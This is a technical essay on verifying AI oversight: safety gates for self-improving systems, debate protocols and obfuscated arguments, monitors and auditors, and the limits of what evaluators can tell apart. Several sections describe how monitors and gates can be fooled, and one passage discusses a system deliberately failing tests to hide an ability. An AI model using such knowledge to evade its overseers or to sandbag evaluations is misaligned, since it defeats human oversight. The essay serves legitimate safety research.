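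As with ordinary sequences, such a rate is often unavailable, but there are two metastable substitutes. In the pointwise version, nearly every run has a stable window before some bound, though the window may come at different times in different runs. In the uniform version, the same window is stable in nearly all runs. A reviewer who has to schedule a single inspection period for many copies of a system needs the uniform version.

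The falling monitor shows how a uniform bound can hold whatever the probabilities are. This derivation does not come from the literature.

1. Let the monitor's value be random, but still only fall and stay between 0 and 1.
2. Every run has at most nine unstable windows, so the average number per run is at most nine.
3. That average is the sum, over all windows, of the chance that the window is unstable. Over the first 200 windows, these chances therefore add up to at most nine.
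4. At least one of the 200 windows has a chance of at most 9/200, or 4.5%.

So some window of 1,000 observations within the first 200,000 is stable with a probability above 95%. The 200,000 limit holds for every probability distribution, but the stable window may differ between distributions. A tester can look for that window by running the system many times.

Neri and colleagues' metatheorems guarantee bounds of this kind for large classes of proofs about random processes. The bounds don't depend on the probability space, so a tester can use them without knowing how likely each outcome is. They do depend on a limit on the random quantities, such as the range from 0 to 1 here. Neri and colleagues also found that nearly all known bounds for random processes are either full rates or uniform, and that the uniform ones often come from applying one function a fixed number of times, as with the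 ten windows.

Their metatheorems also yield a full rate of almost sure convergence from a proof that avoids most uses of excluded middle, but guarantee only a metastable rate from a classical proof. A tester who needs to know when a value will start to stay close to its limit should therefore look for a constructive proof.

### How large is too large?

In the fullest recent demonstration of proof mining in probability, Arikök and colleagues extracted an explicit bound for self-avoiding walks. They used logic to plan the extraction, but needed new mathematics to make the bound smaller.

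The original proof used the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent draws approaches the expected value, to show that long chains of random blocks move at a constant speed. It then rearranged them into chains with a different speed. Logical methods could extract a bound from this step, but the finite counterpart of the law made the cut-off for block lengths a tower of exponentials. The more direct argument avoids the law and reduces the cut-off to a double exponential. Whenever a chain of blocks leaves a certain cone, a reflection puts it back, and the assumed average length of the blocks limits both the number of reflections needed and the loss from each one.

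The final result still contains a tower, because a later part of the proof applies the double exponential about log(1/v) times to cover walks that get at least vn from their start in n steps. Improving the double exponential to a single one would leave the tower, but Arikök and colleagues calculate that a polynomial bound, which mathematicians expect to be the true one, would remove it.

The bound is very weak in practice. It implies that a walk of n steps very probably stays within n/e^(c log\* n) of its start, where c is a positive constant and log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. For a million steps, log\* n is 3. For 10^80 steps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, it is 4. Mathematicians had already proved a bound of about n/log n on the hexagonal grid, where exact formulas are available. Arikök and colleagues also mention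 a reported improvement to roughly n^(3/4), which OpenAI released in October 2026, but they do not confirm it. Extraction gave the first explicit bound on the square grid, but a new proof idea can improve a bound far more than a better extraction can.

Kohlenbach reports that all but two of the bounds he has helped to extract are at most primitive recursive, so they can be computed using only loops whose length is known in advance. Such bounds can still be too large to use in a test, because towers of exponentials are primitive recursive too. A tester should therefore calculate the bound for the actual tolerance and window length before planning anything around it. A bound of 10,000 observations can serve as the length of a test. If the bound is 10^100, the tester can ask for shorter windows or accept a larger tolerance, and look for the step in the proof that contributes most to the size.

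Even if the bound is unusable, a tester can watch until a stable window occurs, which may be very early. But if none has occurred, the tester has no usable deadline after which to conclude that something has gone wrong.

### A risk budget for self-improvement

No published work appears to apply proof mining to a theorem about AI oversight. The closest applications are in stochastic optimization, which uses random samples to improve a solution step by step. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses Lean to verify that Q-learning, an early method for learning from rewards, converges almost surely. The proof rests on the Robbins-Siegmund theorem. Researchers have already used proof mining to get metastable rates for that theorem, so someone could try to extend them to Q-learning. This would bound how long learning takes to settle, but it wouldn't establish whether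 a checker can catch a violation.

One recent oversight theorem does concern infinite sums. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and bₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of the bₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

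The theorem is about classifiers, which reduce each proposed change to a few features and decide from those. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, so any set of feature values that contains safe changes also has some chance of containing unsafe ones. A standard inequality then gives bₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where C depends on the overlap and β is between 0 and 1. For example, if β is 2/3 and the gate's risk falls as δₙ = 1/n², then bₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and these terms add up to about 3.6 C, however long the system runs. Proof mining has nothing to add here because the proof already contains an explicit bound.

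The theorem holds only when the risk falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that if the risk falls as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite and the best classifier may achieve unlimited total benefit. A classifier therefore does not always have to give up one of the two conditions.

The infinite statement would be hard to use even where it holds, because any finite record is compatible with both a finite and an infinite total. Scrivens also proves a ceiling for N proposals, which covers every way of dividing a total risk budget B among them. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes both follow bell curves, whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart. The expected number of safe changes accepted, if all N proposals were safe, is then at most

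N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Take 1,000 proposals, a budget of 1 and Δ = 1.

1. The risk per proposal is 1/1,000.
2. Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, and adding 1 gives −2.09.
3. Φ(−2.09) is 0.0183.
4. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 18.3 accepted changes.

A budget of 1 is permissive. If all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, with a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Reducing the budget to 0.05 lowers the ceiling to about 1.9.

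The separation Δ matters even more. The following values come from the same formula with a budget of 1:

| Separation Δ | Ceiling for 1,000 proposals | Ceiling for 1,000,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 87.2 |
| 5 | 972 | about 597,000 |

Scrivens measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical control systems, which are small enough to give a classifier almost no useful information. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, reports that all 18 classifiers tested failed, including one that classified all its training examples correctly. But the headline comparison, 87 accepted changes for a classifier against 500,000 for a verifier, assumes Δ = 1 and a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes. At Δ = 5, the classifier's upper bound is higher than the verifier's total, even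 after a million proposals.

The ceiling keeps growing with N, so it doesn't prove that total benefit is finite, but a reviewer can check reported figures against it. For example, if a developer reports a separation of 1, a total risk of at most 1, and 100 acceptances among 1,000 safe changes, these figures can't all be right under the bell-curve model.

### How verification avoids the ceiling

Scrivens avoids the ceiling with a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. The gate starts from a controller verified on a fixed list of scenarios. Let m be the controller's smallest distance to an obstacle in any of these scenarios. Let L be a number such that moving the parameters by a distance d moves the controller's path by at most L·d. The gate accepts new parameters if they are less than m/L from the original ones, because the path then moves by less than m and can't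 reach an obstacle. On a controller with 240 parameters, L was 13.75 and the radius m/L was 0.0208. All 200 changes tested within that radius were safe, and the gate accepted about 29% of proposals.

Scrivens describes this as the difference between classification and verification, but the information available to the gate explains it better. "Accept if the distance is below 0.0208" is also a yes-or-no rule based on one feature. It succeeds because that feature picks out a region with safe changes and no unsafe ones, and the overlap assumption rules out any such region. A classifier that received the distance as an input could apply the same rule. The theorem therefore gives reviewers a reason to check what information a gate uses before asking whether it is a classifier or a verifier.

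The guarantee also depends on L, which is hard to obtain for large models. Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were "safe", meaning that the model's error measure on ordinary text stayed below twice its starting value. But Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions, multiplying the result by five as a precaution, and such a sample can miss a direction in which the error rises much faster. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* acknowledges that at this scale the guarantee holds only if the estimate is correct. For up to 17,408 parameters, a calculated bound replaces the estimate.

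The term "unbounded benefit" has a further limit here. A gate with a fixed centre can accept changes forever, but the parameters always stay within m/L of where they started. To go further, someone has to verify the new controller and measure its margin m again. The companion paper does this repeatedly and warns that the margin can shrink from one round to the next. If the system's improvements push it towards the edge of what is allowed, the margin is likely to approach zero, and so is the size of the changes the gate can accept.

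## Checking whether the witness can be found in feasible time

A search that is certain to end may still take too long to use as a test. Suppose a program misbehaves on exactly one 300-bit input, and nobody can tell from its code which one. Trying every input could take 2^300 runs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, an algorithm is *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time, which is also what "tractable" means in Agarwal's trilemma. Efficient algorithms can still be slow, but exhaustive search is impractical for all but very short inputs.

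### Programs that find an algorithm's mistakes

*Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin, Santhanam and Williams, 2024) studies when a proof that algorithms must fail also gives an efficient way to find inputs on which they fail. Suppose f gives the correct answers to some problem and A is an algorithm meant to compute f. A *refuter* for A is an efficient algorithm that takes a length n and outputs an input x of that length. For infinitely many n, A(x) must differ from f(x). If every algorithm in some class has a refuter, the theorem that none of them computes f is a *constructive separation*.

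The refuter may depend on A, just as plan d depends on its checker. The input it prints has to be n bits long, because there are only n inputs of log₂ n bits and the refuter would have time to try them all. The refuter may fail at some lengths, so a tester might have to try several lengths.

Plan d is easy to find because writing it takes little longer than copying the checker. But self-reference is not known to work against every efficient algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (2025) shows that every solver expressible in a certain small language misclassifies an instance built from its own code. Showing that every efficient algorithm errs on SAT would prove P ≠ NP.

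### Asking an algorithm about its own mistakes

In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) gave a different way to find the mistakes. Let B be an efficient algorithm that is supposed to solve SAT but doesn't.

1. Use B to search for a setting that satisfies a formula. If B calls the formula satisfiable, set its first variable to true and then to false, and ask B about the two shorter formulas. Continue with one that B calls satisfiable until no variables are left. A program can then evaluate the result without B.
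2. If B calls a formula satisfiable but rejects both shorter versions, stop and return all three. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its shorter versions is, so B is wrong about at least one of the three.
3. Write the statement "this search fails on some satisfiable formula of length n" as a logical formula φ. This is possible because an efficient program can check any proposed example, consisting of a formula and a setting that satisfies it.
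4. Run the search on φ.

Suppose the search really does fail on some satisfiable formula of length n. Then φ is satisfiable, and there are three possible outcomes.

| Result of the search on φ | What the tester gets | Evidence of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| B rejects φ | φ, which B gets wrong | The assumption that the search fails at length n |
| B contradicts itself | Three formulas, at least one of which B gets wrong | The contradiction |
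| The search satisfies φ | A satisfiable formula x on which the search fails | A second search, on x |

In the last case, the second search can't succeed. Either B rejects x even though the tester has a setting that satisfies it, or B's answers on three formulas contradict each other. The method therefore never returns more than three formulas. When B's answers contradict each other, the tester can show that B is unreliable even without knowing which answer is wrong.

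The method assumes only that B fails, and nothing about P versus NP. It also leads to random tests. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* shows that if no efficient randomized algorithm solves SAT, then for each such algorithm there is an efficient generator of random formulas on which it errs almost a third of the time. Gutfreund and colleagues also found a single generator that works against every such algorithm, though the algorithms err less often on its formulas. This generator produces ever longer formulas rather than a fixed list of tests, and takes slightly more than polynomial time.

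The same method can test a checker that enforces a ban on an operation, although this application does not come from the literature. Suppose that plans receive inputs, and the checker C must refuse a plan if some n-bit input makes the plan perform the forbidden operation within T steps. This problem is as hard as SAT, because a plan can treat its input as a setting of a formula's variables and perform the operation if that setting makes the formula true. A tester can search for a harmful input one bit at a time by running C on copies of the plan with the first few input bits fixed.

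The tester then writes a plan W whose input describes another plan p and an input a. W performs the forbidden operation if p does so on input a within T steps and the search with C finds no harmful input for p. If C's mistakes make the search fail, some input makes W perform the operation. Either C wrongly approves W, or the tester can use C's answers about W to find a contradiction or a plan on which the search fails. W needs a longer deadline than p because it runs both p and the search. This could make the test impractical for a large checker, even though the test takes only polynomial time.

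### Easy theorems with elusive witnesses

Chen and colleagues describe the intuition that the theorems with the easiest proofs have the easiest witnesses to find as "wildly inaccurate". They prove that for most of the major conjectures that efficient algorithms can't solve some class of problems, including P ≠ NP, any proof would automatically provide refuters. This is true even of problems whose answers nobody knows how to check efficiently. For some of these, the right answers to shorter instances are enough to work out the right answer to a longer one. A refuter can then look for the shortest input on which the algorithm's answer differs from the one implied by its answers to shorter inputs. The algorithm is right on all shorter inputs, so it must be wrong on this one.

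By contrast, many limits proved long ago have no known refuters. A streaming algorithm, for example, reads its input once and has little memory, like a monitor that can't store the whole log. It can't reliably tell whether two long lists share an item. But a refuter that could efficiently produce lists on which any given algorithm of this kind errs would settle a long-open question about randomized algorithms, even if the refuter could consult a perfect SAT solver.

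The majority problem, a common audit task, shows why. An auditor has a log of n entries, each marked compliant or violating, and must determine whether the share of violations is below 1/2 − ε or above 1/2 + ε. Every method needs about 1/ε² queries, which is on the order of 10,000 for ε = 0.01, and random sampling achieves this. If the true share is 49% or 51%, sampling 10,000 entries gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time, and sampling 100 does so about 42% of the time.

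A tester can easily expose the auditor who samples only 100 entries by generating long logs with a biased coin. How to do this without the coin is still an open question. Chen and colleagues prove that if sufficiently simple circuits could print logs that defeat every auditor that makes too few queries, then P ≠ NP. Their proof starts by assuming that P = NP.

1. Suppose P = NP. Then every log that such a simple circuit prints has a short description, from which one can compute any entry.
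2. P = NP also makes learning easy. An auditor can learn a good approximation of the description from about 1/ε entries, multiplied by a factor that grows only as a power of log n.
3. The auditor then samples from the learned description, which requires no further queries to the log.
4. For small ε, this takes far fewer than 1/ε² queries and gives the right answer for every log the simple circuit prints. So the circuit isn't a refuter for this auditor.

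If ε is one in a million, 1/ε² is a trillion, so the auditor saves queries whenever the extra factor is below a million. The theorem requires ε to shrink faster than one over any fixed power of log n as the log grows, so it doesn't apply to a fixed margin of 0.01. The argument is still a reason to test auditors on random logs rather than regular patterns, because auditors might learn the patterns.

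In some cases, no deterministic refuter can exist. Consider the strings of length n that no program shorter than n − 1 bits can print within a certain time, a time-limited version of high Kolmogorov complexity. An algorithm that always answers "this string is not one of them" is wrong about every such string. But a refuter that printed one would, together with the number n, be a short program that prints it quickly, which is a contradiction. A tester that picks a string of length n at random will find one more than half the time, because fewer than half of those strings have such a short program. Chen and colleagues also show that if NE ≠ E, a conjecture about exponential time, then some problem in NP has no refuter even against the algorithm that always answers yes.

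### When random search is enough

If a program can confirm the witness, random sampling may be enough to find it. In a problem called LossyCode, one program compresses every n-bit string to n − 1 bits and another tries to restore it. The task is to find a string that isn't restored correctly. Korten, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles*, explain why this is easy. There are only 2^(n−1) compressed strings, so at most half of the original strings can be restored correctly. Each random draw therefore finds a suitable string with probability at least one half, and running the two programs confirms it. The probability that twenty draws all fail is less than one in a million. The same test would work on a monitor whose developer claims that it stores every possible log in fewer bits without loss.

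Korten and colleagues prove that another search is equally hard. Suppose a developer claims that a method can take any list of m logs and return a short program that predicts one bit of a log from the bits before it, with at least 60% accuracy on that list. If each log is 1,000 bits long and the program is at most 1,000 bits, their condition guarantees that some list of 1,011,000 logs refutes the claim, and a random list of that size almost certainly would.

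In *Total Search Problems in ZPP*, Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2025) study the class of all search problems in which a solution always exists, a program can check it efficiently, and a randomized algorithm can find it efficiently. Almost every natural example they know of reduces to a problem called LossyCode. Finding an algorithm's mistakes often belongs to this class if the algorithm errs on a noticeable share of random inputs and a program can compute the right answers.

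### Proofs that come with fast programs

A witness extracted from a proof in Peano arithmetic may take far too long to compute, so proofs in weaker theories are more useful here. In the 1980s Samuel Buss introduced the theory S¹₂, which restricts induction so that proofs can use only reasoning of roughly polynomial-time strength. Stephen Cook had earlier developed a related theory, now known as PV₁. As Arteche, Atserias and colleagues (2025) state in *The Proof Analysis Problem*, if either of these theories proves that for every x there is a y with an efficiently checkable property, then some efficient algorithm computes such a y from x.

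A PV₁ proof that every circuit of a certain size errs on some input would therefore give us a refuter, as long as a program can compute the right answers efficiently. Chen and colleagues point out that this also means PV₁ can't prove the theorem if there is no efficient refuter.

Some claims have a further "for all" after the "there exists", such as "there is a component that no attack breaks". A program may be unable to check a proposed component for such a claim. Jan Krajíček, Pavel Pudlák and Gaisi Takeuti showed in 1991 how to extract a game between a student and a teacher from proofs of these claims. The student, an efficient algorithm, proposes a component. If an attack breaks it, the teacher supplies that attack, and the student uses it to make another proposal. For a proof in PV₁, the student succeeds within a fixed number of rounds, however large the system is. The program that finds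 the release with the fewest errors could need as many revisions as the first release had errors. In practice, a red team would have to play the teacher, and if it overlooked an attack, the student would stop too early.

Some older proofs also contain efficient algorithms. In *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) examined gate elimination, the main technique for proving that unrestricted circuits of a certain size can't compute a given function. For example, it shows that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its n input bits are 1.

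The proof fixes input bits one at a time and simplifies the circuit. For instance, it can remove an AND gate with a 0 among its inputs, because that gate always outputs 0. If the circuit stops depending on one of the remaining bits, flipping that bit leaves the output unchanged. But flipping any single bit changes XOR, so the circuit is wrong on one of the two inputs. If this never happens, the circuit keeps shrinking until a program can try all the remaining inputs. For n = 1,000 input bits, this method efficiently finds an error in any circuit with fewer than 2,997 gates, whereas trying every input could take 2^1,000 runs.

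Carmosino and colleagues can also check circuits with exactly 3(n − 1) gates, even though some circuits of that size compute XOR correctly. Researchers had already described all the correct ones, and the checker uses this description to skip parts of the search that contain no errors. The checker is sound, complete and efficient, but only for this one function and size.

The proof system also affects how easily a witness can be extracted from a proof. Arteche and colleagues studied proofs that a formula has no short refutation in Resolution, a simple proof system. A formula may lack a short refutation because it is satisfiable and so has no refutation at all. If the proof is itself a short Resolution proof, an efficient algorithm can extract a satisfying assignment from it. But if the proof is in Extended Frege, a stronger system, even deciding from it whether the formula is satisfiable is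 NP-complete. A reviewer who wants an example from a developer's proof might therefore ask for a proof in a weaker system.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

The method for SAT relied on making an algorithm contradict itself, but some false claims withstand a great deal of questioning. Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov (2026), in *Efficient Adversaries*, studied a game in which an adversary claims something impossible, such as having put a huge number of pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The questioner works backwards through a supposed refutation and asks which of its steps are true. For Resolution refutations up to a certain exponential size, an efficient randomized adversary avoids contradicting itself at least 90% of the time, even though counting the pigeons immediately shows that the claim is false. The paper also shows that a similar adversary for Extended Frege, with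 a claim about small circuits for SAT, would lead to a surprisingly powerful algorithm, provided that Extended Frege can efficiently prove certain facts about SAT.

In AI debate, a proposed method of oversight, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims and continue with one of them until the remaining claim is simple enough for the person to check. The method works only if an honest debater can find the false part of a dishonest argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way this can fail, now known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

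*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and a dishonest debater says that x is prime. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor of x. The honest debater can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that x isn't prime without finding a factor. This is a nonconstructive proof that some interval contains a factor, but neither debater knows an efficient way to find out which, so the honest debater has no witness to show the judge.

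*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a related limit for step-by-step reasoning. If each step sets one variable of a circuit, anyone can check the finished result by running the circuit. But deciding whether a solution is still possible after a given step is NP-complete. So even if finished work can be checked, there may be no efficient way to find the step that ruined it.

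In the prover-estimator protocol, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into q smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error and on whether the prover got its direction right.

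Suppose exactly one of the q smaller claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1/q probability of being false. The prover will most likely choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 1/q, so the reward is small. If this happens again in the next round, the error is at most 1/q². The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding its flaw.

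Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover, with somewhat more computation than the prover uses. For an honest prover to win, the argument has to meet two conditions:

- The prover can correctly answer every question that arises when the claim is broken down.
- The argument is *ρ-stable*. If each smaller answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε.

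For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. The conclusion fails only if a quarter of the supporting studies are overturned, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its smaller claims to be true, ρ is 100. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

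Meeting the guarantees can also take a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. This is a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the breakdown. For ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about one in four million. The estimator's error must be smaller than this reward, and its computation grows with one over the square of that error, which multiplies the computation by more than 10^13. These are worst-case guarantees, so a trained system might need much less.

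The definition of stability also had to change. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an earlier preprint defined it with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each smaller claim on its own. A team that built a test on the earlier definition would need to recheck that test.

### Do surprising properties have short explanations?

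A checker could avoid a long search if every surprising property of a system had a short explanation in the system's structure. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. The conjecture adapts the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

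The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits to 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2^20 inputs of the right form, about a million. If the outputs were random, each would end in ten zeros with a probability of 1/1,024, so one would expect about 1,024 violations. The probability of none at all is about e^(−1,024). The conjecture states that there is an efficient verifier V with two properties:

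- For every circuit C with property P, there is a short explanation that V accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that V accepts.

If the second figure were 100%, the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP, which means there would always be a short proof when no solution exists. Most complexity theorists think this is false. The 99% version is much weaker, because V may accept some circuits without the property. For instance, if a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, the chance that it has property P is about 1/e, or 37%. If V accepts every circuit with this structure, it will be wrong for about 63% of them. In oversight, an accepted explanation would therefore be a reason to take a safety claim seriously, but it wouldn't prove the claim.

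The conjecture remains open. The Center formulated it in 2023 but, according to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, had not worked on it directly for some time, although belief in it partly supports the Center's overall agenda. A commenter on the post says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Researchers proved a simpler version about counting triangles in networks, but concluded that this setting was too simple to be interesting. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

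In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show that certain wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs, so it would be very surprising if no input in a large set gave an all-negative output. They argue that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, including inside AI models. Random networks are only a first step, since training changes the weights.

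Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center points out that a disproof could show that every verifier misses a circuit with property P without identifying one. According to *Low probability estimation*, the Center's more recent, related conjecture is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the system's structure can do at least as well.

### When a hardness assumption turns out to be false

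Many theorems about feasible witnesses depend on unproved assumptions, and one of the best-known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, takes at least 2^(δn) steps for formulas with n variables, for some positive constant δ. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose title gives a running time that grows more slowly than every such exponential. Neither result settles P versus NP, which was still open in early December, because a running time can be below every 2^(δn) and still exceed every polynomial.

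Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then checking this property takes exponential time" remain valid, but they are no longer a reason to think that checking takes that long. Carmosino and colleagues mention one such theorem, about how hard it is to find the smallest circuit that matches a partial table of outputs. Arteche and colleagues prove an equivalence under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT requires exponentially large circuits. That assumption is also false, because an algorithm that runs in T steps gives circuits not much larger than T. Their method for extracting settings from Resolution proofs doesn't depend on this assumption.

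The refutation doesn't automatically make checking easy. Using the new algorithm requires translating the checking problem into 3-SAT, which may add many variables. For a plan with an n-bit input and a deadline of T steps, a standard translation uses at least about T variables. If T is much larger than n, the new algorithm could take longer than trying all 2^n inputs.

Newer assumptions may not last long either. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) uses a core idea from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to refute an algebraic hypothesis that other researchers had proposed the same year. Some theorems rely on cryptographic assumptions to show that no efficient test can detect certain kinds of tampering with an AI model. A reviewer should check the current status of those assumptions too.

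| Result | Assumption | Status of the assumption, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At most three formulas, one of which a given SAT algorithm gets wrong | The algorithm fails on SAT | Depends on the algorithm |
| Every efficient SAT algorithm has a refuter | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Simple refuters for the majority problem would imply P ≠ NP | None | Not needed |
| Some problem in NP has no refuter against "always yes" | NE ≠ E | Open |
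| The equivalence proved by Arteche and colleagues | 3-SAT requires exponentially large circuits | False |
| Neither debater can find the interval that contains a factor | Factoring is hard for the debaters | Unproved |

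## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows

Most tests extracted from proofs are one-sided, meaning one outcome settles a question and the other leaves it open. For example, the plan built from a checker's code can prove that the checker is unsound, but not that it is sound. For some tests, what a result shows also depends on whether the system is trying to pass.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

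*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the evaluator rather than the system under test. It describes each evaluator by the groups of inputs that look the same to it, because an evaluator can't grade a distinction it doesn't detect.

One example has twenty inputs, each a worked solution with either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the digit, so it can't distinguish a valid solution from a flawed one with the same digit. In the *echo test*, the evaluator sends an input, and the system passes if it returns something the evaluator can't distinguish from that input, which here means any solution with the same digit.

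Suppose a system misreads every 8 as a 3.

1. A valid solution ending in 8 and a valid solution ending in 3 look the same to the system, so it gives both the same reply.
2. That reply ends in one digit, which can't be both 8 and 3.
3. The system therefore fails on at least one of the two, provided the evaluator sends both.

The argument works for any two inputs that look the same to the system and different to the evaluator.

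Suppose one system reads both the reasoning and the digit, and another reads only the digit. If both always reply with a valid solution that has the right digit, their replies are identical on all twenty inputs. A pass therefore shows that a system distinguishes at least the ten digits, but not whether it also reads the reasoning.

No other test that this evaluator can grade requires a system to make more distinctions than the echo test does. Mahran proves that a system that makes enough distinctions to pass the echo test also makes enough to pass any test whose acceptable replies depend only on what the evaluator sees, as long as every input has an acceptable reply. But making distinctions doesn't require much skill. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without being able to solve anything.

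A failure shows that the system can't make a distinction only if the system passes whenever it can. A system that reads every digit correctly could return wrong ones on purpose. Treating failures as a sign of concealment would be worse, because the evaluator would accuse a system that honestly misreads an 8 and clear one that reads the reasoning and hides it.

Adding a second evaluator that reads only the reasoning helps, because together the two can tell all twenty inputs apart. A system that passes their joint test must read the reasoning. But a system that hides this ability can keep replying with valid solutions and fail on the ten flawed ones, just as a system that can't read reasoning would. The evaluators therefore still can't tell whether a failing system is hiding the ability or lacks it.

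The proof about failures assumes that the system always gives the same reply to inputs it can't tell apart. A system that guesses at random instead has at most a one in four chance of passing on both inputs in such a pair, and sending each input five times reduces that chance to less than one in a thousand. A bigger problem is that most language models can copy a prompt, and Mahran counts any system that can copy its input as distinguishing every input. By that definition, a language model's wrong answers usually come from a lack of skill rather than an inability to tell inputs apart, so for these models the result about passes is more useful than the one about failures.

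### Which requirements a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle's second theorem identifies the rules for which some finite piece of evidence is conclusive. It covers rules that judge a plan only by its visible behaviour, meaning the forbidden operations it performs, the values it publishes and the answers it returns. A *finite record* lists the first few visible events on each of finitely many inputs. The theorem states that a set of plans is confirmable exactly when a program can list finite records such that a plan belongs to the set if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them.

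If such a list exists, a program can run any plan on the inputs in each record and return yes when the plan's behaviour matches the record. Conversely, a confirmable set must meet two conditions, both because of the halting problem.

- Nothing a member does later can remove it from the set. Suppose p belongs to the set, while q does everything p does and then something more that disqualifies it. Build a plan that behaves like p while secretly running a program M, and that goes on to behave like q if M stops. This plan belongs to the set exactly when M runs forever, which no program can confirm for every M.
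- Every member qualifies after a finite amount of behaviour. Suppose p belongs to the set, but no finite part of its behaviour would be enough. Build a plan that behaves like p until M stops and then goes silent. On input n, it gives M at least n steps before doing anything visible, so if M ever stops, the plan shows only finitely many events in total. Again, it belongs to the set exactly when M runs forever.

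A violation of a ban meets both conditions, because a record that contains the forbidden operation proves the violation. Compliance with a ban fails the first condition, because a plan that has not yet performed the forbidden operation can still perform it later. Answering every request fails the second condition, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

Every rule must count the plan that never does anything visible as either compliant or violating. If some plans comply with the rule and others violate it, the theorem implies that no program can confirm every plan in the same category as that one.

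### Replacing "never" with "first"

Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements so that a visible action by the plan proves compliance. For example, one could replace the rule "the plan never deletes the backups" with "the plan copies the backups to a second site before it deletes anything". If a plan finishes the copy at step 300 without having deleted anything, it has complied, and nothing it does later changes that. Anyone can check this by running the plan again for 300 steps.

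A finite record can confirm compliance with the new rule only if the rule requires the plan to make the copy. The rule could instead mean that if the plan ever deletes something, it must have made the copy first. A plan that has done nothing so far satisfies this reading, but it could delete the backups on its next step, so compliance is no easier to confirm than before. Pérez-Acle does not discuss the two readings, but the difference follows from the theorem.

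The rewritten rule also gives up some of what the original provided:

- It permits deletion once the copy exists. A plan could then delete the backups, followed by the copy, unless something else protects the copy.
- A harmless plan that never touches the backups now breaks the rule unless it copies them.
- Violations become harder to confirm. A plan that deletes first has clearly broken the rule, but a plan that has neither copied nor deleted anything might still do either.
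- The rule has to name particular runs. "Copy first on every input" would again require an infinite amount of evidence.

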